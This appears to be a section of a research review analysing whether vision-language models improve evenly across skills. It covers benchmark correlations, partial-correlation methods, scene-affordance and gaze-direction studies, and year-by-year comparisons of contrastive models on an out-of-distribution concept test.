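A general factor is a statistical pattern in which scores on different tasks rise and fall together, and it can have several causes. If the cause is one underlying ability that determines every score, newer models with more of that ability should improve on every task. But Krakauer notes that models also train on overlapping data from the internet, and that developers optimise them for well-known tests. Either could produce the same pattern, so a strong general factor is not enough to show uniform progress.

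### Removing general ability

Partial correlation measures how closely two tasks are related once we have allowed for general ability. For tasks A and B, it takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of general ability, G, such as each model's average score on the other tasks.
2. Fit a line that predicts the score on A from G, and subtract the prediction from each model's actual score. The remainder shows how much better or worse the model is at A than its general ability suggests.
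3. Do the same for B.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of remainders.

The following formula gives the same result:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) / √((1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²))

If A and B correlate at 0.66, and each correlates with general ability (G) at 0.8, the partial correlation between A and B controlling for G is (0.66 − 0.64) / 0.36, or about 0.06. General ability then accounts for nearly all of the correlation between A and B.

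Gabburo and colleagues applied this method to 45 VLMs with downloadable weights. The average correlation between tasks was 0.66, but it fell to 0.09 after they controlled for general ability, measured by the average score on the remaining tasks. The seven pairs of tasks within the same family, such as questions about text and questions about tables, still had an average partial correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the other 71 pairs (p = 0.009).

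They concluded that abilities do not improve together, but the fall to 0.09 is weak evidence for this. If all 13 tasks depended on one general ability and every pair correlated at 0.66, removing the average of the other 11 tasks would leave a partial correlation of about 0.08, almost exactly what they found. A partial correlation near zero means that general ability accounts for most of what the tasks have in common, which can still be a lot.

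A better sign of unevenness is the share of each task's variation that general ability doesn't explain. In the same calculation, the average of the other tasks explains about 63% of the variation in each task, leaving 37% unexplained. Some models were extremely uneven. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model specialised in transcription, scored 81.8 on copying out text, the second-best result, but only 19.7 on entity extraction. General-purpose models were uneven too. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the only commercial model tested, came first in translation and twenty-seventh in converting pages to Markdown.

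The test may also overstate how strongly the tasks are related. A Qwen model wrote the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than others of the same size. Their advantage was about three times as large on tasks scored by similarity to the reference answers as on other tasks. A shared writing style would raise Qwen models' scores on many tasks, and so raise the correlations between those tasks.

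The result also depends on how researchers measure the general ability they remove. Navasardyan and Davtyan measured it with nine tests that did not involve spatial or physical reasoning, so anything specific to spatial reasoning stayed in the partial correlations. The average correlation fell only by about half.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 text-only models on 19 reasoning tasks. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Removing the effect of model size, a rough proxy for ability, lowered the average correlation by only a quarter.

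| Study | Models | Average correlation | What the researchers removed | Average afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabburo and colleagues | 45 VLMs | 0.66 | Average score on the remaining tasks | 0.09 |
| Navasardyan and Davtyan | 51 VLMs | 0.49 | General ability on nine other tests | 0.25 |
| Kearns | 4,395 text-only models | 0.64 | Number of parameters | 0.48 |

Kearns also tried to identify the general factor. A standard linear analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. It correlated with model size, and Kearns interpreted it as a proxy for size. A second analysis, which included size and assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, split the variance mainly among three factors (41%, 36% and 14%). The split was nearly the same when size was left out, so the change of scale, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to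 have broken up the dominant factor. The apparent strength of a general factor can depend on the scale, just as a difference between slopes can.

### Uneven profiles behind similar scores

Even when models' scores on two tasks are strongly correlated, their rankings can differ greatly between the tasks. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 18 VLMs on Bio-VQA, a set of 24 tasks about plants, animals and other organisms. The tasks fall into four groups: naming an organism, recognising its features, judging quantities and positions, and telling whether two photographs show the same individual animal.

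The six correlations between these groups averaged 0.66, and a single factor explained 62.2% of the variance. Yet the median model moved 5.5 places out of 18 between groups. Phi-3.5-Vision, for example, was at the 8th percentile for naming organisms but the 64th for recognising individuals.

The correlations ranged from 0.93 between features and spatial tasks to 0.43 between naming organisms and recognising individuals. With only 18 models, the confidence intervals were too wide to rank one pair above another. But across many pairs of tasks, the correlation averaged 0.75 for tasks in the same group and 0.53 for tasks in different groups, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0005).

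In *PRISM-VLM*, Park and Kim (2026) found a similar mixture in 42 compact VLMs (models with up to 10 billion parameters or in a developer's low-cost tier). They scored each model on seven measures, using 6,238 items from public tests. Accuracy on single questions correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on several questions at once, and at about 0.85 with both counting and choosing the more accurate of two captions. But the tendency to keep a correct answer when a user questions it correlated at no more than 0.26 with any other measure.

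Qwen3-VL-2B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini had almost the same overall score, between 0.569 and 0.576. Qwen3-VL-2B kept 89% of its correct answers under pressure, compared with 31% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 36% for GPT-4.1 mini. But the Gemini and GPT models were more accurate on single questions and at counting.

### Why correlations don't show a trend

All these correlations compare models with one another, whereas a trend compares models from different dates. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example:

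| | Scores on task A | Scores on task B |
|---|---|---|
| Three models from 2024 | 40, 50, 60 | 30, 40, 50 |
| Three models from 2026 | 60, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 50 |

Within each year, the correlation between A and B is 1. Across all six models it is 0.63, close to the average in the document study. Yet scores on A rose 20 points while scores on B did not change. This could happen if large models are better than small ones at both tasks, but improvements in training between 2024 and 2026 helped only with A.

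A general factor can also be strong when one task is unrelated to it. If 12 of 13 tasks correlate with each other at 0.7 and the last correlates with none of them, the first principal component still accounts for 67% of the total variance.

Scores on two tasks can also be highly correlated when one improves much more than the other. The naming tasks in Bio-VQA, which ask for an organism's phylum, class, family and other ranks down to its scientific name, have an average correlation of 0.84. But moving from the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3 to the 38-billion version raised the score for class by 18.7 points and the score for scientific name by only 6.5. This comparison is between model sizes, not release dates, but gains can also be uneven between older and newer models.

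In a sample of models spanning several years, the oldest do badly on almost every test and the newest do well. Scores on unrelated skills can therefore be correlated because both skills have improved over time. Krakauer makes this point about text models, and the research group Epoch AI makes it about its own comparison of tests. The correlation reflects shared progress, but a single figure for the whole period can't separate that progress from differences between models of the same age.

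The general factor may also change in strength. In Krakauer's data on four text benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 on. The second group included models trained to reason at length, which were especially good at mathematics. With so few models, the drop could be due to chance.

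Park and Kim tested successive models from the same developers on the same items, so their results allow a direct check. The table compares the first and last models in two product lines, at the lowest reasoning setting available. Scores are percentages, and each average weights the seven measures equally.

| Measure | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | GPT-5.4 mini (April 2026) | Change | Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | Gemini 3 Flash (November 2025) | Change |
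|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 61.6 | 69.2 | +7.6 | 68.6 | 74.1 | +5.5 |
| Several questions at once | 36.6 | 48.6 | +12.0 | 46.8 | 56.0 | +9.2 |
| Counting | 49.3 | 61.7 | +12.4 | 57.3 | 65.1 | +7.8 |
| Choosing the right caption | 74.6 | 82.7 | +8.1 | 90.0 | 93.7 | +3.7 |
| Following format instructions | 84.3 | 87.1 | +2.8 | 79.1 | 81.0 | +1.9 |
| Resisting trap questions | 70.8 | 42.3 | −28.5 | 71.6 | 73.4 | +1.8 |
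| Keeping correct answers | 34.9 | 28.2 | −6.7 | 31.4 | 71.0 | +39.6 |
| Average | 58.9 | 60.0 | +1.1 | 63.5 | 73.5 | +9.9 |

A trap question asks about something that is absent from the image, misdescribed or impossible to make out. In OpenAI's line, resistance to these questions fell by 28.5 points while accuracy on ordinary questions rose. The two models released in between, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, scored 51.7% and 52.9% on resistance, so the fall began before the latest release. Across the 42 models, however, resistance correlated at roughly 0.4 to 0.6 with most of the other measures, so models that did well on those tended to resist trap questions better too.

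These are only two product lines. The two measures that fell probably depend as much on how a developer trains a model to respond as on the model's visual ability. Counting and caption choice, which depend more directly on vision, improved in both lines.

Whether a model line improves overall can also depend on the method of averaging. Park and Kim's overall score is a harmonic mean (seven divided by the sum of 1/score), which gives most weight to a model's weakest measures. By that score, OpenAI's line got slightly worse, from 0.531 to 0.523, although its plain average rose by 1.1 points. The rule for combining slopes applies only to plain weighted averages with fixed weights.

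### The case for a single index

A single overall score may still be enough for many purposes. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories. This correlation is the rationale for the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues.

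*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also analyzed language models, reports a figure of almost 70%, although up to three factors were larger than chance would produce.

There is similar evidence for VLMs. The first component of Navasardyan and Davtyan's spatial tests correlated at 0.95 with general vision-language ability, as measured by their nine other tests. In Bio-VQA, the same three models were in the top five for all four groups of tasks, so Rayeed and colleagues considered all three safe choices for any task. They found that the large changes in rank were mostly among weaker models. In cases like these, someone who wants a good all-round model could rely on a general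 index.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that it takes eight or nine dimensions to explain 95% of the variation among VLMs, because one large factor can explain well over half of the variation while many small ones explain the rest.

The index is less reliable for any one ability. Its median correlation with individual benchmarks is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, even though the index includes those benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a second, much smaller component of borderline statistical significance, which it sums up as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision", and also bad at mathematics. A model with that profile would have weaker vision than its general score suggested.

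## Studies that relate scores to release date across many models

Few studies fit VLMs' scores on particular types of task to release date. Rosenberg and colleagues did so for 18 models on five groups of scene-understanding tasks. They focused on affordances and concluded that newer models were no better at them. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested only whether models could tell what a person in a photograph is looking at. They compared 75 models and also concluded that newer ones were no better. The evidence supports the conclusion about gaze fairly well, at least for models up to the end of 2025, but the evidence on affordances is too weak to distinguish slow improvement from none.

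### Scene understanding in 18 models

Rosenberg and colleagues' 15 tasks fall into five groups of three:

- General knowledge: describe the scene, name the type of place and list the objects in it.
- Affordances: list what a person could do there, tell a blind person how to walk through it and say where one could sit.
- Sensory experiences: imagine the sounds, smells, loudness and temperature.
- Affective responses: say what emotions the place would cause, how safe it would feel and how attractive it is.
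- Future casting: say how much the scene is likely to change, and how.

The researchers used 40 photographs of everyday places from their lab's unreleased collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. In all, 2,043 people wrote descriptions, ten for each photograph and task. Each model wrote 100 descriptions for each photograph and task under each of three sets of instructions.

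In place of accuracy, the researchers used the scaled cosine distance mentioned earlier:

distance = (d − L) / (U − L)

Here d is the median cosine distance between the model's descriptions and people's descriptions of the same photograph. L is the typical distance between one person's description and the average of the others. U is the distance expected between descriptions of different photographs, set at the 95th percentile. For example, if d is 0.44, L is 0.30 and U is 0.70, the result is (0.44 − 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.35. A result of 0 means the model's descriptions are as close to people's as people's are to one another, and 1 means they are as far from people's as descriptions of a different photograph would be.

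The table shows the average distance in each group when models received the same instructions as people, and how much the distance shrank as models got newer. A positive trend is an improvement.

| Task group | Average distance | Trend | 95% interval for the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.18 | −0.005 | −0.03 to 0.02 |
| Future casting | 0.14 | 0.028 | −0.002 to 0.06 |
| Affective responses | 0.29 | 0.039 | 0.009 to 0.07 |
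| Sensory experiences | 0.34 | 0.043 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Affordances | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.002 to 0.06 |

The trends are per standard deviation of release date, which is roughly six months, judging by the models' public release dates (about the start of 2024 to September 2025). The regression also controlled for model family, set of instructions, and whether a model's weights can be downloaded.

Affordance descriptions were the least like people's. Averaged over all three sets of instructions, their distance from people's descriptions was 0.178 greater than the mean of the other four groups (p = 0.0045). Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that affordances were not improving, because the interval for the affordance trend includes zero. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) went further and cited the study as showing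 that affordance tasks were "uniquely resistant to improvement" across the 18 models.

### Are affordances flat or undetermined?

By this report's definitions, affordances are undetermined rather than flat, and the data lean slightly towards improvement. The interval for their trend only just includes zero, and its upper end, about 0.12 a year, is higher than the estimated trend for any group. At that rate, affordances would make up the 0.178 gap in a year and a half. The estimated trend is probably closer to 0.03 than to the paper's 0.02, because the midpoint of the interval is 0.029.

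Future casting and general knowledge also lack a significant trend. Future casting has the same interval as affordances, and general knowledge has the lowest trend of the five groups. Only general knowledge has an interval that rules out gains as large as those estimated for sensory and affective tasks, so it is the best candidate for a flat category. Its average distance of 0.18 left some room to improve.

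The researchers compared each group of tasks only with general knowledge. To show that affordances are falling behind, they would have had to compare the affordance trend directly with the trends of the groups that improved. If we use the midpoint of the interval, the trend for affordances is about 0.01 below that for affective tasks and 0.014 below that for sensory tasks. The paper's reported comparisons have standard errors of about 0.02, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

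Even the improvement in the other groups is uncertain. The trends for sensory tasks (p = 0.02) and affective tasks (p = 0.03) differed from the trend for general knowledge, but these were two of four such comparisons. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons would require the smallest of the four p-values to be below 0.0125, so neither difference would be significant.

The intervals for every trend in the table are probably also too narrow, because the regression had a random effect for task but none for model. It used 2,430 distances from 18 models, one for each combination of model, task, instructions and method of turning text into vectors. It therefore treated the 135 distances from each model as almost independent evidence about the effect of release date.

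The mix of models could also have biased the trends. The GPT family, for example, ran from GPT-4 Turbo, a large model for its time, to GPT-5 mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5. The regression had no term for model size. If size matters more for affordances than for other tasks, including newer but smaller models would have understated the trend for affordances.

### Instructions and explanations

The tests with different instructions are better evidence that affordances are unusual. Rosenberg and colleagues tried the instructions written for people, a custom set, and instructions that each model wrote for itself. They developed the custom set with GPT-4o mini to get the most human-like answers. Compared with the human instructions, it reduced the distance by 0.27 for sensory tasks, 0.23 for affective tasks and 0.18 for future casting, but made no detectable difference for affordances.

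With the human instructions, the models' descriptions were almost equally far from human ones on sensory tasks and affordances. Better instructions closed most of the gap on sensory tasks, so the models must already have been able to give more human-like answers. The better instructions didn't narrow the gap on affordances or general knowledge, though general knowledge started much closer to the human level.

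The researchers found no sign that style was the cause. Models wrote about four times as many words as people (56.3 against 14.4 on average), but they did so in every task group. Affordance tasks didn't have unusually long instructions, and models didn't hedge more or give more generic answers on these tasks.

The image encoder might also have failed to pass on the layout of the scene. To test this, one of the researchers wrote detailed descriptions of each scene, with distances and directions, and gave them to the newest model from each of the six families in place of the photographs. The average distance on the navigation and sitting tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.22. People who worked from the same text reached 0.11, so the text contained much of the necessary information. The researchers concluded that the encoder wasn't the main problem, since the models did no better without it.

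These six models scored 0.16 with photographs, less than half the average of 0.35 for affordances across all 18 models. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the smaller test left out the task of listing possible actions. Still, they don't support the idea that the newest models are as far from people as the older ones.

The researchers gave the same six models a viewpoint by adding "You are standing where the camera is, facing into the scene" to the navigation instructions and making a similar change for the sitting task. The models' descriptions became slightly more human-like, mostly in the sitting task. The improvement averaged only 0.007, so a missing viewpoint can account for very little of the gap.

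Finally, they examined two collections of image captions, each with about 12 million image–text pairs, of the kind that developers use to train VLMs. Words related to affordances were only slightly less common in the captions than emotional words of similar overall frequency. But the captions almost never addressed the reader as "you", whereas sentences from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, nearly always did. The researchers linked this to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people don't state what is obvious to their listeners. For example, a caption for a photograph of a café is unlikely to mention that you could sit on the chairs.

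The researchers' overall explanation is that VLMs lack a sense of being a body in three-dimensional space, which learning from pictures and text may not be enough to give them. The evidence for this is indirect. A how-to site addresses its readers because it gives instructions, so the contrast with captions partly reflects the type of writing. The researchers call the caption evidence correlational and doubt that sparse training data is the only cause. If newer models are improving at affordances, which is consistent with the trend, ordinary training methods may already be reducing the gap.

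It is also unclear how well the distance reflects a model's understanding of affordances. *Context-Dependent Affordance Reports in Vision-Language Models* (Farzulla, 2026) argues that a sentence about a possible use is a report that can be sensible or mistaken, and that similarity between sentences can't be used to determine which. In Farzulla's experiment, two models named three objects in a picture and a use for each. Rewording the question changed one model's answers more than asking it to answer as a different kind of person did, while the two changes had similar effects on the other model. Unlike Farzulla's measure, Rosenberg and colleagues' has the advantage of a human standard, but a newer model that suggested better seats in less human-like words could still appear not to have improved.

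### Gaze in 111 models

Every question in the gaze study has a correct answer. Each photograph shows one person sitting at a table and looking at one of two to four objects. The model gets the names of the objects in random order and has to choose the one the person is looking at.

In the first round, Zhang and colleagues gave 900 photographs to 111 VLMs. They also showed 59 people 45 photographs each, and the people were right 89% of the time. Random guessing would give about 42%, and only 17 of the 111 models scored significantly above that. Luck alone would put about three models in that group, so some of the 17 probably had a little real skill.

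Release date explained less than 3% of the variance in accuracy among the 75 models with a known date, which corresponds to a correlation of less than about 0.17 in either direction. This rules out a strong relationship, but the study doesn't report a slope with an interval, so it doesn't formally test whether accuracy in this category is flat across release dates.

Any trend was probably small, based on a rough calculation. With 75 models, a correlation of 0.17 has a 95% interval of about −0.06 to 0.38. Even a correlation of 0.38 would amount to 1.5 points a year if the standard deviation was four points for scores, which is plausible when most models are close to guessing, and one year for release dates. At that rate, the models would need about three decades to match people, who scored 47 points above guessing.

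The main study used 1,360 new photographs and fewer models, including an older and a newer one from OpenAI. The researchers registered the design and analysis in advance. They gave each model every photograph 16 times, with a different prompt each time. The table shows accuracy on photographs in which the person looked at the object in whatever way felt natural. The human scores come from the earlier photographs, which were about as difficult.

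| | Two objects | Three objects | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94% | 88% | 76% |
| GazeLLE (specialised gaze model) | 78% | 67% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 64% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Over 16 months, accuracy changed by −1, +5 and +1 points, an average gain of less than two points. GPT-5.2 still scored 30 to 45 points below people.

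The study also tested newer models from two other developers, but only on the new photographs, and it tested their predecessors only on the old ones. Any difference in their scores may therefore come from the photographs rather than the models. With two objects, for example, GLM-4V-9B scored 54% on the old photographs and its successor GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 62% on the new ones. But GPT-4o and InternLM-XComposer2, which were each tested on both sets, also scored higher on the new photographs, rising from 58% to 65% and from 54% to 64%. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 avoids this problem because both were tested on the same photographs.

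### Following the head instead of the eyes

People usually turn their heads towards what they are looking at, so a model can often guess the right object without examining the eyes. To separate head direction from eye direction, the researchers photographed an actor with his head pointed at one object and his eyes at another. They also took matching photographs with his head and eyes pointed at the same object.

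GPT-5.2 was right 45% of the time when the head and eyes pointed at the same object and 28% of the time when they didn't. Across sets of two to four photographs that differed only in the eyes, it gave the same answer to every photograph in the set 58% of the time, compared with about 20% expected by chance, which suggests that it often wasn't using the eyes. In half of those sets, the answer was the object that the head pointed at.

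The researchers then looked at photographs with three or four objects in which the head and eyes pointed at different ones. When GPT-5.2 named one of those two objects, it chose the one the head pointed at 62% of the time if the objects were far apart and 52% if they were close together. All five VLMs in the main study did worse when the head and eyes pointed at different objects, and their errors grew as the two objects got further apart.

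GPT-4o's answers moved further from the object the head faced as the eyes did, so it made some use of the eyes. For GPT-5.2, the same effect narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and the study classed the model as following only the head. The study didn't test the difference between the two models, so these results aren't enough to show that the newer model was worse at using the eyes.

Relying on head direction can't explain all the errors. GPT-5.2 still got more than half of the photographs wrong when the head pointed straight at the correct object, so it was also poor at judging head direction.

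Zhang and colleagues ruled out simpler explanations. People saw the photographs at the same low resolution as the models, and larger versions didn't help GPT-5.2. Telling the models the order of the objects on the table raised accuracy by two points at most, so the problem wasn't matching names to objects. The researchers suspect the training data, in which clear views of eyes are rare and the eyes and head usually point the same way. In line with this, fine-tuning a specialised gaze model on their photographs reduced its reliance on head direction.

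### How far the gaze result goes

Most models in the first round scored at the floor, where real improvement may not show. This limitation matters less for the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 with two objects. Both scored about 15 points above guessing and 30 below people, so a sizable gain would have been visible.

The researchers also used a finer measure, the distance between the chosen object and the right one. Models made larger errors when the objects were closer together, which means they were using relevant information in the image and not just guessing. Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 also did better when the person faced the camera than when the photograph showed a side view. This might be an early sign of sensitivity to the eyes, which are easier to see from the front. It could also mean that GPT-5.2 has trouble judging direction in three dimensions from the side, so the difference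 isn't clear evidence of progress.

A second limitation is that the prompts told models to answer with a letter and said they didn't need to report any reasoning. Half of the prompts in the main study listed steps to follow, such as finding the eyes and tracing the line of sight. These steps made a significant difference only for InternLM-XComposer2, and that difference was under one point. But many newer models are trained to reason at length, which is different from following a list without writing anything down. The study therefore shows little progress when models answer without written reasoning, but leaves open whether newer models gain more from reasoning at length.

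Many of the 111 models were small, and a trend through all models can miss progress among the best ones. Size seems to have mattered little, explaining less than 1% of the variance in accuracy among 106 models with up to about 100 billion parameters. Three of the seven best models in the first round had nine billion parameters or fewer, and they ranked alongside GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the size analysis left out the largest models, so a separate trend for the best models at each date would still have been useful.

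The most important limitation now is the age of the models. The fit to release date covers only the first round, and the newest model in the main study, GPT-5.2, came out a year ago. The jump in clock-reading scores from GPT-5 High to GPT-5.4 High shows how much can change in a few releases. Some evidence suggests that newer models still have trouble with other visual tasks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on intuitive visual reasoning, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. However, this result doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra follows the eyes.

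### Evidence from other kinds of comparison

Other recent studies also address whether progress is uneven, but they don't fit scores to release date. Of these, *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026) comes closest to finding improvement everywhere. It compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 with earlier results for GPT-4 and the original Gemini on VLAT, a standard test of how well people read charts and maps. It broke the scores down by type of chart and type of question, such as finding a value or comparing two values.

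GPT-5.2 beat GPT-4 on all but three of these combinations, and Gemini 3 beat its predecessor on all but two. The differences were mostly large, and the newer models got perfect scores on most question types. The exceptions involved different charts and tasks. For example, GPT-5.2 didn't improve at finding clusters on a bubble chart, and Gemini 3 didn't improve at reading a value from a scatterplot, so the exceptions don't point to one skill that both developers failed to improve.

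The gain on VLAT is good evidence of broad progress in chart reading, but not in skills such as counting or judging gaze, which VLAT doesn't cover. The older models' scores came from a separate study, so differences in the testing setup may account for some of the gain. The newer models score so close to the maximum that VLAT can no longer show which kinds of chart question they are improving on fastest.

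*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, plots models' scores on each ability against their overall scores. Scores on the weakest abilities did not rise in step with overall scores. These abilities were spread over several areas, including reading text, following objects and understanding space, so the average for a whole area could hide them. No model was best at everything, and models with similar overall scores had different strengths.

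Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 items (16%) in all three attempts. Such items keep a category's score down even as models improve on the rest. The plot compares models by strength rather than release date, so it can't show how fast any ability improves.

*What Remains OOD?* (2026) groups 37 contrastive models by release year and compares how well they recognize unfamiliar concepts in each category. The groups are small, with five models from 2021 and four from 2025, and the paper presents the comparison as descriptive because the models also differ in size and training.

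## Studies that compare generations of models on the same images

Two 2026 studies each compared older and newer models on the same images and reached opposite conclusions. In July, Murlidaran and Eckstein reported that generative models now describe photographs about as well as the best human describers, and that four of five types of error have almost disappeared. In October, *What Remains OOD?* reported that later contrastive models weren't reliably better at recognising unusual concepts, and that performance fell in most categories between 2024 and 2025.

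The reported decline comes mostly from comparing one company's models with another's. Progress in describing photographs is real, but the biggest improvement came when general-purpose chatbots replaced specialised captioning systems.

### Recognising unusual concepts

The October study introduced OODConceptBench, a test of 560 concepts, with 80 in each of seven categories. The categories cover things that change over time, fictional or synthetic things, cultural concepts, fine details and textures, unusual environments, unusual viewpoints and sizes, and images in which the text conflicts with the picture. The images came from web searches and image generators, and each is paired with the concept it is meant to show.

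A model recognises the concept if the similarity between the image and the phrase "a photo of" that concept is above the model's recognition threshold. The researchers set this threshold separately for each of the 37 models:

1. They took 2,000 ordinary images, such as handwritten digits and pets.
2. For each image, they calculated the similarity to each of 553 concept phrases and kept the highest value.
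3. They sorted the 2,000 values from lowest to highest and used the 1,901st as the threshold.

Only about 5% of ordinary images would therefore pass for any of the concepts. Separate thresholds are necessary because some models give higher similarity scores than others.

This differs from the usual test of a contrastive model, which takes the highest-scoring caption as the model's answer. Here a model can rank the right concept first and still fail because the similarity is too low, or pass while ranking a wrong concept higher.

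The researchers removed images that resembled common categories or a reference list of rarer ones, which left a full set of 30,752. From these they picked a harder set of 14,285 images that CLIP B/32, an OpenAI model from 2021, scored as poor matches for their own concepts. On the harder set, the mean scores for models from 2021 to 2025 were 22.8%, 48.4%, 41.1%, 51.4% and 52.4%.

Between 2024 and 2025 the mean rose by one point, but scores fell in five of the seven categories, on both the harder set and the full set. This happened because the categories differ in size, not because of Simpson's paradox, since every model was tested on the same images. Things that change over time make up 28% of the harder set, and their 9.9-point gain added 2.8 points to the mean. Cultural concepts make up only 7%, so their 14.7-point fall subtracted 1.1 points. With equal weights for the seven categories,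 the mean would have fallen by 1.4 points.

Over the longer period from 2021 to 2025, scores on the harder set rose in all seven categories, by between 8.1 and 48.6 points.

### Which models represent each year

The change from 2024 to 2025 is a comparison between one Apple model family and one Google family. All three 2024 models are versions of Apple's DFN. Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, trained the DFN models on about two billion image–text pairs that a smaller model had selected from a pool of 12.8 billion. All four 2025 models are versions of SigLIP 2, Google DeepMind's successor to SigLIP, and differ mainly in image resolution. One of the DFN models is larger than any of the SigLIP 2 models in the test.

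The DFN models aren't really from 2024 either. Fang and colleagues published their paper in September 2023, and Apple's download pages for *DFN2B-CLIP-ViT-B-16* and *DFN2B-CLIP-ViT-L-14* show that the files went up at about the same time.

Two of the three DFN entries may be the same model. One is called B/16 and the other B/16 QuickGELU, after a variant of a function that the network uses in its calculations. Apple's page has only one set of trained parameters at that size. According to *open clip*, OpenCLIP's guide to a software library that loads such models, accuracy drops if this function doesn't match the one used in training. The two entries scored 52.8% and 45.2% on the harder set, so the lower score may come from a wrong setting. Without that score, the 2024 mean would be about 54%, and the overall score would have fallen in 2025 instead of rising.

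The 2023 mean is low partly because it includes two models trained on little data. Both come from *DataComp* (2023), which compares training datasets by training models at several scales. One was trained on 128 million image–text pairs, 1% of the number used at the largest scale, and scored 10.6%. The other was trained at an even smaller scale and scored 0.5%. Leaving them out raises the 2023 mean from 41.1% to 46.2%, which removes most of the drop from 2022.

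The 2021 group has the opposite problem, because the images in the harder set were selected to be difficult for one of its models, CLIP B/32. An image could enter that set only if CLIP B/32 gave it a similarity below 0.3031 to its concept. The model's recognition threshold was 0.2949, so it could recognise only images in the narrow range between those two values. Its score dropped from 60.5% on the full set to 15.0% on the harder one. Another 2021 entry has nearly identical scores and is probably the same model, so the model used to select the images seems to count twice in the 2021 mean.

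Models closely related to CLIP B/32 probably share some of this handicap. CLIP B/16, which OpenAI also released in 2021, scored 29 points lower on the harder set than on the full one, while SigLIP 2 scored 20 points lower. Several 2022 models learned from LAION, a public collection of image–text pairs. Fang and colleagues explain that LAION's creators had used CLIP B/32 to discard pairs that seemed mismatched, so those models may be affected too.

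### Comparing models of equal size

*What Remains OOD?* lists every model's scores, so the comparison can be redone with models of the same size. Every year has at least one B/16 model, a "base" model that cuts the image into 16-pixel squares. These models' image encoders are almost identical in size. DFN's has 86.2 million parameters according to timm's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_clip_224.dfn2b*, and Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, give 86 million for theirs.

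The table shows scores on the harder set, with years as the study assigned them.

| Year | All models | Mean | B/16 models | Mean of B/16 | Best B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 22.8% | 2 | 36.6% | 37.4% |
| 2022 | 9 | 48.4% | 1 | 45.7% | 45.7% |
| 2023 | 16 | 41.1% | 13 | 45.2% | 58.3% |
| 2024 | 3 | 51.4% | 2 | 49.0% | 52.8% |
| 2025 | 4 | 52.4% | 4 | 52.4% | 54.4% |

Among models of equal size, the large drop in 2023 disappears and the means rise fairly steadily. If we move the DFN models to 2023, where they belong, the 2022 and 2023 means are the same.

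The best scores support the study's claim that later models aren't necessarily better. Two B/16 models from 2023, one from DataComp and one from MetaCLIP, scored 58.3%, about four points above the best SigLIP 2 model. But the 2025 entries come from a single family, while the 13 B/16 entries from 2023 come from several projects, so the 2025 score is weak evidence of the best that anyone could do by then.

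The next table shows changes by category, in percentage points on the harder set. The first column of changes uses the study's own groups. The others compare the SigLIP 2 B/16 model with three older B/16 models, all at a resolution of 224 pixels.

| Category | 2024 group to 2025 group | DFN to SigLIP 2 | SigLIP to SigLIP 2 | CLIP (2021) to SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change over time | +9.9 | +11.6 | +10.8 | +27.2 |
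| Fictional or synthetic | +3.4 | +3.6 | +2.9 | +21.0 |
| Cultural | −14.7 | −13.1 | +11.9 | −4.5 |
| Fine detail and texture | −2.6 | −3.7 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
| Environment | −3.5 | −4.0 | +6.5 | +16.5 |
| Viewpoint and size | −2.1 | −0.2 | +6.3 | +21.9 |
| Conflicting text | −0.3 | −0.9 | +11.7 | +12.2 |
| Overall | +1.0 | +1.6 | +8.0 | +17.0 |

The original pattern holds from DFN to SigLIP 2, with scores rising in two categories, falling in five and going up slightly overall. But the changes for viewpoint and conflicting text are too small to support firm conclusions. With about 1,900 images of conflicting text, a difference of 1.5 points could easily arise by chance.

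The result also depends on which DFN entry we use. SigLIP 2 is better than the QuickGELU entry in six categories and worse only in the cultural one. With either entry, SigLIP 2 is better on changing and fictional things and worse on cultural concepts.

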